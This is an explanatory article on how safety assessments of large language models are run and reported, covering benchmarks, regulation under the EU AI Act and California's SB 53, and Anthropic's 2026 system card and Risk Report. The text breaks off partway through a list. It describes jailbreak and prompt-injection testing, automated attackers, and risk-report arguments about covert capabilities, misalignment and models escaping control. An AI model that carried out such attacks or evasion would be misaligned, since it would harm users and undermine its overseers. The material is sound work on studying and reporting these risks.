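# Safety assessment reports and visual summaries for hardening large language models

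## What is a safety assessment, and who uses the report?

A safety assessment of a large language model is a planned set of tests of whether the model causes or assists harm, together with the testers' conclusions. Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and then respond to the text they receive. Testers ask the model for help with crimes or weapons, pose as users in distress, try to trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse, or give it control of a computer and watch what it does. They then write a report for people who did not run the tests, who use it to decide what to fix, what to deploy and what to believe about the model.

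Hardening means changing a model or the system around it so that it fails less often, both under attack and in ordinary use. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and can change its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses. The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the model in a product and can change its settings, tools and filters. One company can be both developer and operator.

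### One test, from prompt to rate

Following a single test shows where the numbers in a report come from. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark (a fixed set of tests with a common scoring rule) from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. Each test begins with a prompt, the text that the tester sends to the model. Contractors wrote 24,000 prompts in two equal sets. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories, which are named classes of harm such as privacy, hate or self-harm.

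A privacy prompt in the benchmark might ask for a private person's home address. In some prompts, the imagined user asks directly. In others, the user knows a little about AI safety and tries a mild jailbreak by putting the request in a misleading context. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safety training should make it refuse. The benchmark does not cover expert attackers, who adapt each attempt to the last response, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such attackers would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

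Software sends the prompt to the "system under test", stores the response and gives both to a judge. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, labels each response safe or unsafe. AILuminate combines the verdicts of several language models, and people check a small share of the labels. The judge applies a written policy, which allows publicly available information about a person but prohibits sensitive non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. The label depends only on the response, so refusing a shocking request is a pass.

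The summary rate is then simple arithmetic:

score = (violating responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

If 12 of the 1,000 privacy prompts draw violating responses, the privacy score is 1.2%. To assign a grade, AILuminate divides this by a reference system's score, which is the worse of the two best results among small models with fairly open weights. If the reference score is 1.0%, the ratio is 1.2 and the grade is "Good". If it is 0.6%, the ratio is 2 and the grade is "Fair". The top grade, "Excellent", does not depend on the reference and requires at most one violating response in 1,000.

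Each failure counts against the category of the prompt, so a response that helps with fraud counts against defamation if the prompt was about defamation. The violation rate does not measure risk. Ghosh and colleagues follow the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A violation rate of 1.2% on prompts written to provoke violations does not show how many real people will come to harm. Judges also mislabel some responses, and another sample of prompts would give a slightly different rate, so careful testers add a confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the measured one.

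Tests under attack also need a stated rule for counting attempts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce an unsafe response, and the counting rule can change it greatly. *TrustVis* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing tool that was used to attack Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The tool kept rewriting each attack until the judge labelled a response unsafe or the tool reached the attempt limit. It succeeded on 350 of 520 prompts, a rate of 67% if each prompt counts once. But prompts about violent crime took about 20 attempts each on average, so counting every attempt separately would give a rate below 5% in that category.

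A low rate of unsafe responses means little on its own, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, publishes plain summaries of its tests on its Transparency Hub website. Its election test uses 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%).

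### The model and the system around it

People use a model's weights only as part of a larger system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, repeats a common comparison in which the model is an engine and the system is the car. Besides the model, the system includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can use, the filters that block dangerous requests or responses, and the monitoring that alerts staff when something goes wrong.

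The same model can give quite different results in different products. In Anthropic's tests with political requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the company's programming interface with no added instructions. It did so 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness. A reader who doesn't know which configuration produced a rate can be badly misled about a product that uses a different one. Anthropic tests Claude as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code, without the product's extra safeguards unless the company notes otherwise, so these results describe the model more than the product.

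The distinction also determines who can fix a problem. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on the training of future models. A system prompt can be changed quickly and easily, but the change protects only people who use claude.ai. Other operators who build products on the same model have to write their own instructions or wait for a retrained model.

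Some faults lie entirely outside the weights. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model alone could not have found this fault, and retraining could not have fixed it. Research has tended to overlook such faults. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that researchers concentrate on securing models, whereas practitioners deploy models as parts of larger systems.

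### Four documents

People use "safety report" for at least four kinds of document, which differ in what they cover and who writes them.

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model: its purpose, performance and limits | The developer | With the model |
| System card | A released model, its safety tests and its safeguards | The developer | At release, sometimes with later addenda |
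| Company risk report | The dangers of a company's models taken together, including some it has not released | The developer, sometimes with an outside review | Periodically |
| Test output | Whichever model or system the testers examined | A testing tool or an outside test team | After a round of testing |

The oldest of these formats is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short, standard description of a machine-learning model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template predates today's general-purpose models and has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything under risks, limitations and biases.

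System cards came from the argument that risk arises in the whole product. Developers still use the terms "system card" and "model card" inconsistently, so it is safer to check what a document covers than to rely on its title. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card" in the same list of changes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists mostly system cards and addenda, with one model card for an image classifier.

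Company risk reports are newer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter for each threat model (an account of how a particular catastrophe could happen), and at least the first chapter presents its argument as numbered claims. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the August successor covered an internal model the company does not plan to release. A model that stays inside the company may never get a system card, so the risk report can be the only public document that mentions it.

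The last kind is closest to the raw tests. TrustVis, for example, produces an interactive page with an overall safety score, rates by hazard category and examples of bad responses. Outside teams also produce findings, which often reach the public through the developer. In a statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said its system cards include the results of outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research "where possible and relevant".

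### What each reader has to decide

Ghosh and colleagues designed their top-level grade for people deciding whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A single grade suits these yes-or-no decisions, but most hardening work needs more than that.

A developer has to choose what to retrain, and an average score hides which categories are weakest. When Sun and colleagues tested Vicuna-7b, an older open model, the judges labelled 100% of its responses safe in the category of sex crimes, 92.3% in privacy and 84.8% in sexual content. A developer would look first at privacy and sexual content.

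An operator has to decide whether to deploy the model and under what conditions. This is a separate decision because the same behaviour, such as producing sexual content, may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in an application for children. Security results can also differ by use. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. In Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5, the chance that such an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts is 0.2% in coding and 24.4% when the model operates a computer through its screen. Given those figures, an operator might reasonably let the model write code but keep it away from the open web until extra filters are in place.

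Regulators ask a narrower question, which is whether the developer met its duties. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing (testing under deliberate attack) for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Dhar and colleagues want reports to include that evidence. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal titled the Advanced AI Framework, suggests that an agency check whether the required documents exist, whether the outside evaluator was qualified and disinterested and had enough time and access, and whether anyone found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one of its options, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. That option should be read with some care because Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules.

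The public mostly has to decide whom to believe. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw non-public material and judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. The conclusion can still be true, but an outsider who knows of the review has good reason to be less confident in the company's rating. Anthropic has itself proposed a demanding standard, under which a reader with only the public information should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with full access.

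### From test to retest

In hardening, the report is one stage in a cycle of testing, reporting, diagnosis, repair and retesting. Sidhpurwala and colleagues work through an invented case of a public chatbot that answers health questions. After complaints rise, staff discover that questions about celebrity wellness trends can lead the chatbot to give plausible but dangerous medical advice. The team records this as a finding, which is one documented safety failure or weakness with the evidence for it, and gives it an identifier so that others can track it. They diagnose it as a new form of a known weakness. The engineers leave the model's weights unchanged, but make the filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and add a line to the system prompt telling the model to defer to a medical professional. They test the change, deploy it and publish a new version of the system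 card that lists the finding and the repair.

The retest is the easiest stage to do badly. If the team repeats only the questions from the complaints, a pass shows little except that the model now handles those questions. The team also needs new questions of the same kind that nobody consulted during the repair. Passing this held-out test is evidence of a general improvement. MLCommons therefore has two sets of prompts, one for developers to practise on and a confidential one that produces the official grade. The health team should also try harmless questions about celebrities' diets, since a filter that reacts to famous names may well block them.

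Attackers adapt too. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. That is a large improvement against this attacker, but one trained against Haiku 5.5 would be a harder test.

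## What should a safety report contain?

A safety report should contain enough evidence for someone who did not run the tests to judge whether its conclusions are right. One of the most detailed guides is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Most criteria have a minimum requirement, a stricter one for full credit and an explanation of why readers need the information. The explanations mostly apply as well to tests for privacy or self-harm, so they are a good starting point for a general list of what a report should contain.

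### The model, the threat and the test

The report should begin by stating the exact version of the model used in each test and which safeguards were active. A developer may test an early version that is less capable than the one it releases. It may switch the safeguards off to approximate what an attacker could do after getting past them, or leave them on to see what ordinary users would get. Both tests are useful, but readers can't safely guess which one produced a given result. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. The extra training that removes refusals may also damage other abilities.

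Readers also need to know who might cause harm, by what route, and which of the model's abilities would help them do it. Without this description of the threat, readers can't decide whether a test measures anything that matters. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. It would be much less relevant to a threat from trained virologists, who already have those skills.

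The developer should state in advance which scores would be reassuring. In another made-up example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so the developer should run more tests. If the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the score, or never gives one, readers can't tell whether any result would have worried the developer.

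Test construction covers the number of questions, how the testers chose them, the form of the answers and the scoring. These details can hide a real change in a model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

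Testers also need to report how hard they tried to draw out the behaviour (known as elicitation), including the prompts, the tools they gave the model, the time limits, the number of attempts and any efforts to get around refusals. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and reaches 63.7% with better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts. If the model refused some questions, the report should state how many and how many hours testers spent trying to overcome the refusals. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model was unable to help or would have helped a more persistent attacker.

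### The judge, the results and the examples

If people judged the responses, the report should say how many judges there were, what qualifications and instructions they had, and whether they knew which responses came from a model. It should also say how often the judges agreed, preferably using a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a model was the judge, the report should give its name, any changes made to it, its instructions and a comparison with human judgements. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which model judges recognised responses from their own model family and scored them higher. Without details about the judge, readers can't tell whether a lower rate of unsafe responses reflects a safer model or a more lenient judge.

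The results should include the average, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. With 1,000 prompts, a violation rate of 1.2% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 2.1%. Without the intervals, a buyer who sees 1.2% for one model and 1.6% for another can't tell whether the first is safer. In dangerous areas, the report should also include the worst result, since a single detailed answer about a weapon could do great harm even if the average answer is useless.

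A safety report should also compare each score with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts, an earlier model or the same model without its new safeguards. If the baseline is human experts, the report should define "expert", because a biologist who has never worked with viruses may be a poor comparison for a virology test.

Example failures show readers what was counted as a failure. Two violations can carry the same label even though one is a careless sentence and the other is a complete set of instructions. Reed and colleagues discuss a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The report gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one question and answer for each test, with a note on whether the example is typical.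 Randomly chosen examples are better evidence than examples the developer picks, because a developer could pick its mildest failures. A developer or operator who has to repair the model needs a fuller record of each finding.

### From results to the release decision

A report should list the important things the testers did not examine, such as long conversations, tool use, or languages other than English. Without this list, an operator can easily mistake the absence of bad results for a good result. Dhar and colleagues point out that a claim to support many languages does not show which ones anybody tested. They used public documentation to fill in a sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. The card lists evaluations in 63 languages but no safety evaluations.

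The developer should then describe the repairs it made, when it made them and whether it repeated the tests afterwards. Suppose a developer finds a serious weakness in May, retrains the model in June and publishes the May result in July. That result describes a model that nobody can use any more, and readers can't tell whether the repair worked. STREAM covers the safeguards that were active during a test but has no criterion for repairs made after it, so a report could meet every criterion without describing them.

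The report should describe the risk that remains after the repairs. This may be the most useful part for operators, since it shows which protections they have to add. The description should be specific, because calling the risk "acceptable" doesn't help an operator choose a filter. For example, a developer might write that the model rarely follows hidden instructions in code but still follows them too often on web pages.

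The last part is the decision to release the model and the reasons for it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to connect their overall conclusion to the evidence and to state what evidence would disprove it. They also ask for predictions about how models will perform in the near future, any notable disagreements over the results, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. This time matters because companies often test under heavy commercial pressure, and final results that arrive the evening before a launch probably have little influence on it. Readers who don't know how the company decided can't tell whether the tests could have stopped the release.

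A report can include all of this and still describe a badly designed test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard measures the quality of reporting, not whether a model is safe. However, complete reporting makes it easier for outsiders to recognise a bad test.

### What makes one result reproducible

Each score needs its own documentation if others are to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a public website that collects evaluation results and shows what information is missing from each. To decide what information to look for, they reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed technical and policy staff who work with evaluations. The paper gives the number of interviews as ten in some places and 12 in others. In June 2026 the site covered 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results.

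The site treats two settings as the minimum needed to repeat an ordinary test: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, in a response. A low maximum can cut off a response before its harmful or correct part. Tests of agents also need the name of the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work. The site flags any result with one of these fields empty, and it flags nearly all results.

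Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that these fields are only a minimum. The fields leave out the hardware and the random seed, the number that makes a random process repeatable. A report on a safety test also needs the system prompt, the active filters, the judge and its policy, and the number of attempts per prompt. Without these, a result can pass the site's reproducibility check and still be impossible to repeat as a safety test.

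The site also measures how well each benchmark is documented. There are 28 fields, and each gets a score from 0 (empty) to 1 (complete). A field with four parts, of which two are complete, gets 0.5. The total is a plain average:

completeness = (sum of the 28 field scores) ÷ 28

A benchmark with 14 complete fields, two half-complete ones and 12 empty ones therefore scores 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%. All fields count equally, although a missing explanation of the score is surely worse than a missing list of similar benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as evidence of a good evaluation, even though it isn't.

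A hierarchy of five levels helps readers of safety reports see exactly what a score refers to. The table applies it to two examples. The first is a hypothetical supplier's claim that its chatbot has a violation rate of "1.2% on AILuminate", the MLCommons benchmark. The second is a real score of 80.6 from a sample card by Dhar and colleagues for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Level | Meaning | "1.2% on AILuminate" | 80.6 for OLMo-2 |
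|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks with a common subject or origin | AILuminate | Tülu 3, judging by the name |
| Composite | A named combination of several benchmarks, if there is one | None | Unclear |
| Benchmark | One set of tests with a scoring method | The confidential set for official grades | Tülu 3 Safety |
| Split | One part of the benchmark | Privacy, with 1,000 prompts | Missing |
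| Metric | The scoring rule | Violating responses as a share of all responses | "N.A" |

The supplier's claim covers only one of 12 hazard categories, so a customer worried about self-harm learns nothing from it. The figure would be even weaker evidence if it came from the practice prompts.

The OLMo-2 score is harder to use. If 80.6 is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, it helped with almost one in five. If it is an average that also includes harmless requests, some of the missing points could come from over-refusal. A developer who had only this line of the card wouldn't know whether to make the model stricter or more permissive.

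The same hierarchy lets readers compare results from different testers. The site flags a comparison when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, and lists any differences in settings that it can find. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. The flags need some checking because some apparent disagreements may be comparisons of two different tests. In a sample of benchmark names, the software identified the right benchmark only 77.4% of the time.

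### EvalCards and STREAM

Dhar and colleagues propose EvalCards, a format for a short summary of all the evaluations of one model. It is a separate project from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. Each card has fields for the model's input and output types, languages, ability tests, safety tests and any outside assessments. For each test, the card gives the benchmark, the metric, the score and how the testers prompted the model. Dhar and colleagues want the card to be easy to write and read, and they want developers to put it where people find models, such as next to the download or in the documentation for programmers.

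STREAM covers a single test in much more depth. It adds the threat, the thresholds for concern, the quality of the judges, the elicitation, the comparison with people and the interpretation of the results. An assessor gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. But its scope is narrow. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities, and is not sufficient for red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, or for studies that measure how much a model helps human participants.

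EvalCards, unlike STREAM, includes a way to challenge the report. Dhar and colleagues ask developers to name the team that handles complaints, link to a form, and publish the criteria and timetable for responses. If an outsider's finding is confirmed, the developer should correct the report or test again. This makes the report part of the hardening process, because an operator who discovers a new failure knows where to send it.

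The two proposals also differ over links. Dhar and colleagues suggest linking to a fuller description of each benchmark, which keeps the card short. STREAM counts information only if it appears in the report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper is easy to find, because McCaslin and colleagues worry that important details will otherwise get lost. This rule makes reports longer, but it suits safety tests better, since developers often modify a published benchmark, and the original paper would then describe a different test. A sensible combination would be an EvalCard as the first page, followed by a STREAM-style entry for each important score.

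### The EU's Model Report

Companies can ignore both of these proposals, but some have legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and it requires developers to test models with such risk. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Under Commitment 7, a developer that signs the Code must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, before putting a model on the market.

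| Measure | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | How the developer built the model, what it can do, how people use it, which versions exist and how their safeguards differ. Also the intended behaviour, including topics to refuse and the system prompt |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable and by what margin, what would make this reasoning fail, and how the company made its decision |
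| 7.3 Evidence | The risks, all relevant test results and methods, at least five random samples from each relevant test, the safeguards and their limits, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no independent evaluator took part |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Anything about the model that materially changes the general risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |
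| 7.6 Updates | A new version, with a list of changes, when the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. For the most capable models, an update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| 7.7 Access | The report without redactions by the day of release, unless national security law requires them, and updates within five business days |

Measure 7.2 is unusually demanding because it requires a developer to write down, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its own argument would stop being valid. If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report. Suppose a developer accepts a risk because the model can't use a web browser. If it later adds a browser, it has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before the new version goes on sale. The report therefore has a practical use after release, unlike one that only records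 past tests.

The random samples in Measure 7.3 are also useful. Five responses are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to reveal a confused question or a judge that labels obvious refusals as unsafe. The AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also include any response or sequence of actions that is important for understanding a risk.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports. Any signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report immediately and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk, but it can leave out the full evidence. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the regulator sees the test results.

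### California's transparency report

California's law has looser requirements for evidence, but the report it requires is public. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

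California's statute requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with basic facts, but only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Published summaries of the law differ on who must publish the report. A bill analysis for the California Legislature describes it as a duty of large developers, while summaries from two law firms apply it to all frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the basic report this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) does too, but a quick reader might conclude from it that every report must also include risk assessments.

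| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps under the company's safety framework | Large developers only |
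| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year | Large developers only |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use, normally every three months | Large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
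| Avoid such statements about following the company's own framework | Large developers only |

Under SB 53, the basic report contains almost nothing about safety. A start-up with a very large model and little revenue could comply by listing the model's languages and intended uses and providing a contact form. A large developer has to say more, but only in summary. The law doesn't require it to publish the number of test questions, the uncertainty or any examples of failures. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practice. Developers can put the required information in a system card, so they may not need to write a new document.

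The required assessments also cover only extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad advice to many suicidal users in separate conversations would probably fall outside this definition. Operators concerned about everyday harms can't rely on the law for the results they need.

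An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed this requirement, so the final law makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved but doesn't require them to involve any.

### Both regimes in late 2026

Both regimes have begun, SB 53 on 1 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. By 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the state's Department of Technology must begin annual reviews of the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Latham & Watkins point out that these reviews could lead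 to changes in which companies the law covers.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, and the European Commission was to be able to impose fines for breaking them from August 2026. The Code remains voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the training threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to adjust the threshold and to review the Code regularly, for example every two years.

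### What to publish and what to withhold

When a developer is open about its safety tests, outside experts can notice faulty ones, other developers can adopt good methods, and readers don't have to take the company's word for everything. But some details could help people do harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out the critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Details of a jailbreak that the developer hasn't yet fixed could also be misused. If a developer publishes a whole test, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass from memory.

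These are good reasons to withhold specific passages, but they rarely justify withholding results. An attacker gains little from knowing the model version, the threat, the number of attempts, the judge's reliability or the overall rate of unsafe responses. Rates for each hazard category are somewhat more useful to an attacker because they show where the model is weakest. But the attacker would still have to find an attack that works, and operators need these rates to choose their filters. It therefore seems better to publish most of them and delay only those that would point to a serious, unrepaired weakness.

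A dangerous example can still be informative after redaction. In a made-up case, McCaslin and colleagues remove the name of a pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps from a question and its answer. They leave the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can see that the test demands a long, technical plan but not how to carry it out.

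The best arrangement is a pair of reports with the same structure, one confidential and one public. The confidential version contains the full prompts, responses and attack methods. For the public version, the developer removes the hazardous passages and notes at each gap what kind of information is missing, why it was removed, and which outside body has read the original. Under STREAM, a report loses no credit for such gaps if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has received the missing details and provides a statement about them for the public report.

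Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. California's SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but the redaction rule doesn't require them to send that text to anyone. Someone reading a report published under SB 53 may therefore know that something is missing and why, but not whether anyone independent has checked the missing text.

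A safety report should label information withheld to protect the public, such as the name of a pathogen, separately from information withheld mainly to protect the company, such as its testing budget. Readers may accept both kinds of redaction, but they should be able to tell which is which, because a commercial redaction can also conceal a weak test.

The value of the outside body's statement depends on that body's access and independence. Confirming only that it has seen the full report shows very little. The reviewers should state what they read, how long they had and whether the evidence supports the public conclusion. They should also be free to disagree in public, as METR did over Anthropic's February risk report.

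## What do published safety reports disclose and leave out?

In the most detailed public safety reports of 2026, developers give results for many kinds of harm, acknowledge where a new model has become worse, and explain at least part of the decision to release it. They publish much less of what an outsider would need to repeat the tests, so readers must take most results on trust. Two examples are Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and its August 2026 Risk Report. The card relies on the Risk Report for its overall assessment of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend.

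### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The card's executive summary compares the model's results, topic by topic, with those of earlier models, mainly Claude Opus 5 (the direct predecessor) and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The reasoning from results to decisions is easiest to follow for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic distinguishes abilities relevant to making known weapons (CB-1) from abilities relevant to making new ones (CB-2). Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Anthropic therefore placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1 and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because this decision depends on the comparison with Mythos 5.1, anyone who thinks Anthropic misjudged that model has the same reason to doubt the decision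 about Opus 5.5.

The cyber results also affected the release. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both earlier models on every cyber test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. The company kept its Opus 5 policy but temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its filters' false alarms. In the meantime, the filters will probably block some legitimate work in security products.

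| Topic | Result for Opus 5.5 | What Anthropic adds about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Cyber attacks | At least as capable as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider margin for now |
| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances | Nothing alongside the result |
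| Longer conversations | Better on biological weapons, worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations | Nothing alongside the result |
| Security tasks as an agent | Most helpful with legitimate and dual-use tasks, but least likely to refuse malicious ones | Tests ran without the released product's extra safeguards |

Anthropic links results to decisions mostly for the extreme risks covered by its formal policy. For surveillance and influence operations, it reports that the model got worse but doesn't say alongside the result how large a decline would have delayed the release. Readers may wonder whether any result on these topics could have delayed it.

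The agent result is harder to interpret because Opus 5.5 may be more likely to help with security work of every kind, which would explain why it both helps defenders more and refuses attackers less. The released product's filters may make up for some of the drop in refusals, but an operator who relies on the model itself to recognise malicious requests has less protection than before.

The launch announcement leaves out most of this. The short safety summary at the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions the best scores so far on the company's automated alignment test, fewer actions that are hard to reverse and better resistance to prompt injection. It doesn't mention that the model was the least likely to refuse malicious security requests.

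### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. It is 186 pages long and examines three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, so readers can identify which step of the argument seems weak.

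Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Claims 2 to 4 concern misalignment. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and present across many situations very unlikely, and expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Claims 5 and 6 are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. Together, these claims support the conclusion that the risk is low.

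Claim 3, on severe and pervasive misalignment, carries much of the weight. If it is wrong, the next line of defence is Claim 6, under which safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Claim 3 itself has four supporting arguments:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
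- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
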